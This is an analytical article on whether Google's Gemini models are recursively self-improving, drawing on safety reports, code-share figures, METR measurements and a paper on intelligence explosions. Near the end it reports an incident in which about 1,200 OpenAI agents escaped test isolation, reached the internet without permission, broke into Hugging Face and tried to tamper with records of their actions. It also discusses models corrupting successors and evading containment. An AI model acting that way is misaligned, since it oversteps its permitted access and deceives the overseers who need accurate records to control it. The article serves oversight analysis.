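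Tuning a kernel is like a game because timing the kernel gives a score within moments. Choosing the architecture of the next Gemini is much less like a game, because a small trial can mislead and a reliable score comes only after an expensive training run.

Brin was more optimistic about algorithms in the same conversation. He said that better algorithms had improved simulations of bodies attracting one another by gravity more than better chips had, and he guessed that algorithms would also contribute more to AI. If he was right, AI systems that discover algorithms are working on something more important than chips. But they would have to find much bigger improvements than a rule for dividing up grids.

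In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. These problems also came with automatic scores, so the results don't settle Hassabis's doubt. The agent loops behind 3.8 Flash would be a better test of it, because they refine a whole model. But the coverage gives no figures for those loops comparable to AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1%, so the evidence for Google's more ambitious claim is much weaker.

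### Self-improvement in robotics

Google also uses "self-improvement" for work that doesn't improve Gemini. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published on the day of Argon's general release, lists "research and self-improvement" among four uses of the model. The phrase means that Argon improves robot actions through simulation and repeated attempts on real hardware.

In another demonstration of the method in the post, Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which has to drop drink cans into a pedal bin. Argon first builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises balancing on three legs while the fourth presses the pedal. It then tries the real bin, and two other agents check the positions of the foot and hand before the robot lets go of the can.

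Argon remains the same model as the robot gets better at using the bin. Rao also describes Argon labelling recordings of robots, for instance by estimating how far a task has progressed. Google could use such labels to train a later Gemini model, but that would be a separate step from the practice with the bin.

| Example | Stage affected | What the model does | Who sets the goal and checks | Does it enter a later Gemini? |
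|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash models (cited by Brin; agent loops described by Google) | Probably post-training | Agents evaluate and refine the model | Undisclosed | Yes, 3.8 Flash; any link to Argon is undisclosed |
| Joint work (Brin) | Undisclosed | Probably writes code and runs experiments | Researchers take part; the division of work is undisclosed | That is its purpose |
| Control of computing resources (Radar Digital) | Undisclosed | Agents direct part of the computing power | Undisclosed | That is its purpose |
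| Argon quota (Jain) | Post-training | Probably generates and grades data, and helps with experiments | Teams request the quota; the checks are undisclosed | Probably |
| AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues) | Efficiency of training | Proposes faster code | Engineers choose the target; an automatic evaluator scores the results | Yes, through 1% less training time |
| Robotics (Rao) | None | Practises and corrects a robot's actions | A user sets the task; agents help to check it | No, unless Google trains on the resulting data |

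## Whether the models' help speeds up Google's AI progress

Google's models do part of the work on later Gemini models, but their help doesn't necessarily make those models arrive sooner or turn out better. Brin said that AI development inside the company was speeding up, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same week, has a heading in its part on AI research and development (R&D) that reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Under the next heading, Google reports that AI is taking over some components of the research while people remain involved. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, one day before Google shared the roundtable.

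The two accounts are partly compatible. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from a research idea to a finished model, so parts of it may go much faster while the whole process does not. "Significant" does not rule out a small gain. But many people would understand Brin's remark to mean that the models' help had already made AI progress at Google noticeably faster, and Google's finding contradicts that claim.

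### How much of the code AI writes

The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, meaning code that runs in live systems. Coverage of the safety report put the share at over 75%. Decrypt also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, and that people review changes before they are submitted.

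The 75% is a share of the code, and the amount of code is a poor measure of effort. If a programmer spends two days finding a fault that takes a one-line change to fix, and an agent writes 400 lines of routine tests in ten minutes, the agent has written more than 99% of the code.

The 75% figure also covers the wrong code for judging Brin's claim. It covers Google's production code, which includes the software behind Search, Maps and YouTube, and most of that code has nothing to do with making a better Gemini. The scripts researchers write to try out ideas are mostly not production code, so the figure leaves most of them out. AI may write an even larger share of those scripts, since models write most of the research code at the leading companies.

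The 88% is a share of changes, which are sets of edits that a programmer submits together. A change may be one line or a thousand, and "steer or contribute" could mean correcting an agent's plan in one sentence or spending an afternoon rewriting its work. The figure therefore measures how often the models needed a person's help, not how much time that help took. The models finished the other 12% of changes without such help, but someone still had to review them.

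The two percentages are compatible because one measures lines of code and the other measures changes. In 100 changes of 100 lines each, for example, AI could write 72 lines in each of 88 changes and every line in the other 12. It would then have written about 75% of the code, but 88% of the changes would still have needed a person. If people only gave instructions for those 88 changes, AI would have written all of the code, and the same 88% would still have needed a person. A rising share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that Google's programmers are becoming dispensable.

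A single reading of either figure also can't show a trend. If 99% of changes had needed a person in the spring, 88% in October would be a rapid shift towards autonomy, but if 89% had, almost nothing would have changed.

### The internal capability index

Google's internal capability index is more direct evidence about speed, because it measures how good the models are rather than who did the work. An index of this kind combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. If the models' help were speeding up progress, the index should rise at an increasing rate. According to Decrypt, Google's index had risen at a steady rate.

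Whether AI progress has accelerated is partly a statistical question, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows how to test it. The research group fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, and compared how well each predicted results it had held back. The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of four measures of AI capability but not on the fourth, so the answer can depend on which measure is used.

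Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Something other than self-improvement could likewise have caused a bend in Google's index.

An index can also make accelerating progress look steady. Test scores usually rank models in the right order, but equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. If models have almost solved the tests in an index, even a large improvement adds only a few points. An index's developers can prevent this by adding harder tests, but they then have to decide how many points the new tests are worth.

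Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment, which presumably means staff and management attention. The explanation fits Brin's reported efforts to find extra chips for the Gemini team.

Google could check the explanation by working out how much of the extra score came from the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that Argon scored 6 points above the trend, and that doubling the computing power added 4 points to earlier models' scores. If Argon got 2.8 times as much computing power as the trend assumed, those one and a half doublings would explain all 6 points. If it got only twice as much, the other 2 points could come from reorganisation, better ideas, help from AI or luck. With only one model above the trend, nobody can reliably divide those 2 points among these causes.

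The causes also overlap, because when AI finds a way to train a model with fewer chips, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale, the saving looks like extra computing power. Google's explanation may therefore include a little of the AI help it seems to exclude. That help would have to be far larger than AlphaEvolve's 1% saving to change the conclusion.

### Google's thresholds for AI research

Google has defined how much acceleration it would consider dangerous. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, sets Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. Two of these levels concern machine learning R&D.

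| Threshold | What a model must have done or be able to do | Recommended security | Evidence on Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Developers have used it to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 | No significant end-to-end acceleration; the capability index rose steadily |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |

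By these definitions, the findings in the safety report put Argon below both thresholds, and much further below the one for automation. A model that needs a person for most code changes can't replace a whole team, whose work also includes deciding what to try. Even a model that could replace the team would not meet the automation threshold if it cost ten times as much.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, an assessment of an earlier model, explains why the company treats acceleration and automation separately. The two would probably appear together, but either could raise some risks without the other. For example, very fast progress could leave regulators and other overseers too little time to respond, even if people did all the research.

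Neither threshold matches a sense of RSI exactly. A company would cross the acceleration threshold if its models doubled its rate of progress once, even if they never raised it again and there was no accelerating loop. A company at the start of such a loop could stay below the threshold for several generations of models. Brin's remark that Google was starting on RSI is therefore compatible with Argon's placement if he meant a loop that had not yet had much effect.

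Google may judge these thresholds partly by its own rate of progress. For most other dangers, its testers have to allow for outsiders who work harder than they do to get a harmful ability out of a model. The framework makes an exception for AI research, because Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. If Google's own researchers can't get a substantial speed-up from a model, someone who steals it probably can't either.

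The acceleration threshold requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate development, but developers assess a model for release before it has had time to do much of that. The rise in the index up to Argon reflects help from earlier models. Argon's own contribution can appear only in the scores of later models, which are the ones Brin was talking about.

The framework also gives no number for "substantially". Presumably a 10% increase in the rate of progress would fall short and a doubling would count, but Google has to use its judgement for anything in between.

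At the acceleration threshold, the framework recommends Security Level 3, which may include measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone. The level follows a scale by the American research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Google would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk uses inside the company, though it could continue developing the next model.

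Google has some reason to prefer the safety report's finding that Argon is below the threshold, and Brin had some reason to announce progress. The safety report still deserves more weight on the question of speed, because it is based on a measured trend and applies a definition that Google published six months earlier, while Brin's remark, as reported, included no supporting figure.

### Why a high share of code need not mean fast progress

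A simple formula explains how AI could write most of a company's code and leave its rate of progress almost unchanged. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project's time go *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up factor for the whole project is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes coding five times faster, a 100-day project that includes 30 days of coding would take 76 days, which is about 1.3 times faster. If the project includes 75 days of coding, it would take 40 days, which is 2.5 times faster.

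The variable *p* is a share of time, so the 75% of code that AI writes can't be used as its value. If coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI writes 75% of the code, AI has affected at most about 22.5% of the project's time, assuming every line takes equally long to write. The table gives the results for these three cases. All the inputs are illustrative, since Google's own values are unknown.

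| Share of project time affected (*p*) | Speed-up factor if that work goes 5 times faster | Speed-up factor if that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4 |

The need for human help limits *s* as well. Suppose a change used to take a programmer ten hours. With AI, 12% of changes take none of the programmer's time, and the other 88% take three hours of steering and correction. The average is 2.6 hours, so coding goes about 3.8 times faster, however quickly the model writes. Any time spent on review lowers the speedup.

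Measuring *s* in practice is hard. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, deals with one complication, that developers now run several agents at once. If a programmer supervises four agents for an hour and each finishes a task, you could reasonably say that a task took either an hour or fifteen minutes.

One weakness of the formula is that it assumes the mix of work stays the same. When coding takes less effort, researchers write programs they would not have bothered with before. They may test twenty variants of an idea instead of five and find a better one, in which case the models improve faster than the formula predicts. This gain depends on having enough chips to run the extra experiments.

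Other effects make the true speed-up smaller. If engineers write the evaluation software while a training run is under way, finishing the software in a day instead of a month does not make the release any earlier, because everyone still has to wait for the run. More code also means more reviewing. In the 100-day example, five extra days of review would lengthen the project from 76 days to 81 and cut the speed-up factor from 1.3 to 1.2.

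Lifland, Halstead and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They argue that making overall AI progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times more productive. More productive employees still have to share the same chips, and their training runs take just as long.

### A one-off gain and an accelerating loop

Even a real speed-up may be a one-off gain rather than the start of an accelerating loop. The table compares the two for a company that takes six months to develop each model without AI. The speed-up factor stays at 1.3 with a one-off gain and rises from 1.3 to 1.6 and then 2.0 in an accelerating loop. These inputs are also illustrative.

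| Cycle | Without AI help | Constant factor of 1.3 | Factors of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.6 months | 3.75 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 4.6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 18 months | 13.8 months | 11.4 months |

The one-off gain and the loop look the same after one cycle and differ by less than a month after two. A company can easily lose a month to a failed training run or gain one by cutting its tests short, so the difference is clear only after the third cycle. If Google was just starting on RSI in the autumn of 2026, nobody there could yet have known from the pace of its releases whether it had started a loop or made a one-off gain.

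By the earlier formula, if AI makes the work it touches five times faster, it must affect about 30% of project time to speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.3, about 47% for a factor of 1.6, and about 63% for a factor of 2. A loop would require this kind of progression, and a model that only gets better at coding can't produce it. If coding takes 30% of the time, a six-month cycle can't fall below 4.2 months, however fast the coding becomes.

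For the loop to continue, models have to take on the other parts of the work, such as choosing ideas, designing experiments, judging results and shortening training runs. The reported figures on production code don't cover any of these. A rise in the share of experiments that models plan and interpret themselves would be better evidence of a loop than a rise in AI-written code from 75% to 95%.

### METR's measurements of what models can do

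Outside Google, the best-known measurements of whether models could take on such work come from METR. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons of AI models on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

To find a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

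This is strong evidence of the models' capability. A model that can often finish three or four days' worth of skilled programming can write and debug the code for many research experiments, so Brin's description of researchers and models working together is believable. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

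METR's time-horizon figures are much weaker evidence about how fast Google is progressing, since they would be the same if Google's researchers never used Gemini. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the jobs a model can do. A company's speed also depends on how much of its research consists of such jobs, how many chips it has and how long it waits for results.

Time horizons can also grow quickly without any self-improvement. They have grown about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as effective compute, so their growth doesn't require another explanation.

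A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress in a series of models would seem to accelerate while their time horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

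Models have more trouble with work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But designing a useful evaluation is similar to deciding what a research team should work on next, and faster coding does not speed up that part of the project.

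Google's internal figures for real work are far lower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from Google and OpenAI with METR-style time horizons estimated from models' general test scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 41 times Google's internal horizon and 33 times OpenAI's. An estimated horizon of 41 hours would therefore correspond to about one hour in Google's data. Real assignments tend to have unclear goals and depend on other people's code, and benchmark designers remove much of that so that a program can score the result.

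The ratio fits the safety report well. Models that do very well on tests but work reliably for about an hour at a time on real projects would write a lot of code and still need someone to direct them.

### What Google's index could have missed

It is still reasonable to think that Brin was right and the index lagged. The index gains a new point only when Google finishes and tests a model. Changes made in the last weeks before Argon was finished had almost no time to affect its score, and anything Argon has done since then can't have affected it.

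Early gains would also be hard to detect. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, or 6 points in a six-month cycle. If AI help made progress 1.3 times faster for the whole cycle, the next model would score 1.8 points above the trend. If the help began only in the last two months, the difference would be 0.6 points. Individual models might score 3 points above or below the trend for unrelated reasons, so it would take several models to establish the change. In the meantime, an honest analyst would report "no significant acceleration".

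The models' help may be having an effect even if Google's index keeps rising at its usual rate. Because research gets harder over time, the index might have risen only 10 points in a year without AI. If the models' help made progress 1.2 times as fast, it would rise by the usual 12. The models would then be preventing a slowdown, which would be valuable to Google and would count as assisted development, but development wouldn't be speeding up.

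The strongest argument for Brin's view is that Google's newest internal models may be well ahead of anything it has reported on, as he suggested at the roundtable. Evidence from Anthropic shows how much this can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, studied that company's speed directly. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

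Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up factor of 1.7 from AI alone, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8.

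Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one sudden jump. That argument no longer held once he included the internal models. If Google's index stopped at Argon, it could have missed an acceleration in the same way.

The Anthropic result has weaknesses too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google in using AI for research, since Google was late in coding. Still, the study establishes that an acceleration of the kind Brin described was plausible at a leading company in October 2026, so his remark can't be dismissed as describing something no developer had come close to.

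Delays, noise and unreleased models are reasons why Google's measurements might have missed an acceleration, but they don't establish that one occurred, because they would apply equally if it hadn't. Google's position may also have shifted after October. In an interview published at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains. The models that Google builds with Argon's help will be a better test than Argon was, particularly if Google reports how much computing power each used.

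## What others said about when self-improvement begins and what it risks

### Kavukcuoglu's interview in November

Six weeks after Google shared the roundtable, Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over DeepMind from Hassabis in August, credited self-improvement more definitely than Brin had. The Financial Times published Stephen Morris's interview with him on November 29. According to the Arabic version in Al Bayan (2026), a Dubai newspaper, he attributed DeepMind's recent jump in capability and its faster releases to self-improvement. He also said Google would never give up human oversight entirely, because it feared losing control of a superintelligence.

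The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the faster releases. He may not have put it that way. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the interview never quotes him using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and gives no figure for how much it helped.

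Kavukcuoglu's direct quotations describe more gradual progress. He said that no big change had made Google good overnight. Instead, he said, Google had worked out six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and these had succeeded one by one. That puts the decisions in about late April or May, soon after the meeting at which Brin reportedly told staff to shift resources towards RSI. RSI may well have been one of the investments, but Kavukcuoglu spoke of several, and he also credited Google's practice of building its own chips, data centres and models.

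He had been more specific on a DeepMind podcast earlier in November. Faisal reports that he said AI agents controlled only part of the computing power for training the next Gemini generation, while people still decided the direction. This is probably the arrangement Radar Digital reported, and it amounts to assisted development with some of the work delegated to agents.

The interview is hard to reconcile with the October safety report, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The News International reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had already risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Google might have sped up in the weeks between the report and the interview. But with so little room left for more help with code, a sudden change in October or November would have had to come from something else, such as agents running more of the experiments.

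The same figures show that people stayed involved in the work even when AI was used heavily. 91% of changes involved a lot of AI, and about 88% needed human guidance or contributions. If both percentages cover the same changes, at least about 79% of changes had both.

The statements are easier to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu was describing what caused the gains and the safety report was describing how fast they came. Suppose each new Gemini scores 10 points higher than the last, and 4 of those points come from exercises that older models wrote and graded. Self-improvement is then a major factor in every gain, but progress is no faster than before if the previous generation also got 4 of its 10 points this way. On this reading, Kavukcuoglu was describing large-scale assisted development.

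As with the Flash models, smaller and more frequent releases could also explain the faster launches, even if progress has not sped up. Kavukcuoglu was explaining both the launches and the gains, but Google's index measures only the gains.

Both explanations seem more likely than a sudden acceleration, because they fit his own account of bets that paid off gradually. He also had a reason to emphasise self-improvement. Al Bayan reported that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

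### Four Gemini 4 models in five weeks

Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Each balances speed and depth differently. Kavukcuoglu was most optimistic about Neon, a mid-priced model, which he said was setting daily usage records in Google's coding tool, Antigravity.

Related models can share most of their development, so four releases in 36 days may not mean that Google built each one unusually fast. If a company spends eight months on the data, architecture and pre-training for a whole family, then one month on the post-training of four versions in parallel, it can release all four in the ninth month. Counting only the launches would wrongly suggest that it builds a model a week. Google has not disclosed how much work its four models had in common, but they belong to the same generation and came out close together, which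 suggests they shared a good deal.

Carbon is harder to explain as a variant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, wrote at the end of October that it looked like a large leap over Argon, which had come out only two weeks earlier, although outsiders could not use Carbon yet. Two weeks is too short to train and test a much better model, so Google must have been working on Carbon before it released Argon. That supports Brin's remark that the company would be several models further on by the time people saw the video.

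It also means the safety report went out of date quickly. Mowshowitz thought Carbon largely invalidated his own review of Argon's documentation. The leap alone doesn't establish the cause, because a bigger training run could also have produced it. The case for a real acceleration would be much stronger if Carbon scored far above the trend on Google's internal index and extra computing power could not explain the difference.

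### The Gladstone interviews

凤凰网's article on Brin cites a report released that week by Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the security risks of AI. The researchers interviewed for the report expected RSI to begin within 3 to 12 months, or between January and October 2027 if they were counting from its release. Perrigo (2026) covered what appears to be the same report in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, published in Time on October 14, the day Google shared the roundtable.

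The Chinese sentence about the interviewees is ambiguous. It most naturally means that most of them worked at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that "they" expected RSI within a year. Read more loosely, it could also mean that most of the researchers expected this. On the first reading, it is unclear from the article how many agreed.

The coverage also leaves out how many people Gladstone interviewed and how it chose them. A dozen volunteers worried about RSI would be much weaker evidence than a hundred researchers picked at random from several companies. Employees willing to discuss secret work with an outside organisation are probably not typical of their colleagues, but they can see unreleased models, which most forecasters can't.

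The interviewees almost certainly didn't mean assisted development when they forecast a start in 2027, because it had already begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report from May in which Google described using AI in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation. The interviewees must have meant an accelerating loop, or perhaps autonomous self-improvement.

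Brin said in mid-October or earlier that Google was starting on RSI, at least three months before the forecast said it would begin. He was probably using a lower bar for what counts as starting. He might have known something the interviewees didn't, but that is less likely because some of them worked at DeepMind.

The interviewees added that RSI might begin sooner without government intervention. Some had apparently allowed for a delay from regulation, so the forecast reflects expectations about government as well as the technology.

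### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about AI building AI

Google's main rivals were making similar statements, and their meanings varied just as much. Hassabis told Axios in May that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on RSI and that it would bring clear gains in research speed. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) used the term to mean systems that can materially accelerate their own development, which is close to an accelerating loop.

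Anthropic uses a much stricter definition. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves RSI for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that RSI was not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company explaining that, if RSI does arrive, each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement.

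Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in May that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. That date is more than a year after Gladstone's window ends. The two forecasts are compatible if RSI begins in 2027 and models become able to fully train their successors later.

Clark's colleague Evan Hubinger uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes him saying that RSI "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon". He was talking about assisted development, so he doesn't contradict Anthropic's "not there yet". If Brin had made his remark about Anthropic, it would have been cautious by Hubinger's definition but premature by the company's.

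Anthropic has also published a measure of how much research its models do. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from 1% in March. "Leading" meant it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

Google's nearest equivalent is the roughly 12% of code changes that no person had to steer or contribute to. That figure covers production code, while Anthropic's covers research, so comparing them doesn't show which company is further ahead. Anthropic's figure is more useful for judging RSI because it tracks the relevant work over time. But its rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show whether the models had taken over the most important quarter of the work or the easiest quarter to hand over.

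OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. In September, the company announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work, Fortune reported. The name suggests assisted development, since an intern carries out assignments that somebody else has thought of. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further over the summer, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios.

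The abilities of OpenAI's models were more uneven than that. GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which took experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

### The warning of September 2026

凤凰网 ended its report on Brin by noting that AI researchers had warned the month before that people could lose control of the technology without adequate safeguards. The article doesn't say where the warning appeared, but it was probably in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on September 28.

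Its 22 authors include Clark and the eminent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. None lists Google as an affiliation. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that a University of Cambridge programme published the paper.

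They define an intelligence explosion as an extreme accelerating loop in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. In their account, better models act as a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better models. They estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

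Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. The authors use a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*. In the usual form of this model, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness when the total research ever done on it doubles. (It differs from the *r* in the earlier simplified threshold, but 1 is the tipping point for both.)

If AI does all the research, doubling the software's effectiveness also doubles the speed of the research. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the improved AI does it twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*)/2. In the table, the first doubling is set at six months for illustration.

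| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |

The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

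That calculation applies only after full automation, and Google was far from it in October. The estimates also rest on limited historical data. Olson (2026) stressed in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the authors consider an explosion far from certain. They think the productivity gains from AI had not reached the threshold for one but were probably approaching it.

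A shortage of computing power for experiments may be the most serious of several things that could hold back self-improvement. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Millions of AI researchers could test their ideas with little computing power if small trials can predict what will work in a large model; otherwise, most of them would have to wait for chips.

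Training time is another limit, because a large run can take three months or more. The paper suggests that developers could get around this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. Google did something similar when it built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash three weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. The Flash models may therefore be a better example of how a loop could start than of one already accelerating.

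Human control is at risk partly because people would do less of the research. They would have fewer chances to notice a fault and would gradually lose the expertise to recognise one. A model with bad aims could then pass those aims to its successor by corrupting the successor's development, or escape the systems meant to contain it.

The paper's example of failed containment is a real incident at OpenAI. The company gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. None of this required recursive self-improvement, but the same behaviour would be more dangerous in agents building the next model.

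The paper recommends that governments get more information about how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or limit it, and help society adapt if progress speeds up anyway. This could mean having outside evaluators test models before companies use them internally, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and creating procedures for pausing particular research jobs in data centres. The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every developer except a favoured one.

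The reporting they propose would make claims like Brin's much easier to check. Companies would disclose what fraction of research contributions came from AI, how quickly their algorithms were improving, and how they divided spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. With a year of such figures from Google, outsiders could see whether progress had accelerated and whether AI's contribution had grown before it did.

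Other groups went further than the paper and called for limits on RSI itself. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to do so during the UN General Assembly in September. On November 18, a month after Brin's remarks became public, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) singled out Anthropic. The figures Anthropic had disclosed made it an obvious target. Companies that disclose less about automated research attract less criticism for it, which gives them a reason not to volunteer the information the September authors want.

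### The reply that people are still in charge

The usual reassurance is that people still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios pointed out in August. Google's safety report supports the claim about checking, at least for code. This is a good argument against the idea that Google has achieved autonomous self-improvement, but a weaker one against an accelerating loop, because progress can speed up even while people approve every step.

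Reviewers also have to keep up with the amount of work. Reviewing 20 code changes a day at 20 minutes each fills a reviewer's day. If agents submit 100 changes a day and the team hires nobody, the reviewer has four minutes for each. The company could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed everything. Kavukcuoglu's promise to keep human oversight would be more informative with figures for how long reviewers spend on a change and how often they reject one.

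John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, offers a different reason for calm. He told the Associated Press that developers had been using models for years to write code for the next generation, and that experiments in having models train and improve other models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Brin's description of researchers and models working together could fit that history. In the same story, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, replied that companies were now much closer to the bigger leaps. The rise in Anthropic's figure from 1% to 26% partly supports his view.

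*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a reason automated research might not lead straight to general superintelligence. Models could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before they become superhuman in all fields, which would give society more time to respond. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on fast, checkable feedback, and it is unclear how widely that method works. AlphaEvolve had such feedback for its kernel, but Google has much less when deciding what the next Gemini should be.

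Axios noted that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because businesses have to redesign their work and governments have to develop expertise. That delay would give hospitals, courts and schools time to adjust, but it would do little to slow development of the next Gemini, because Google's staff start using a new model before the public can.
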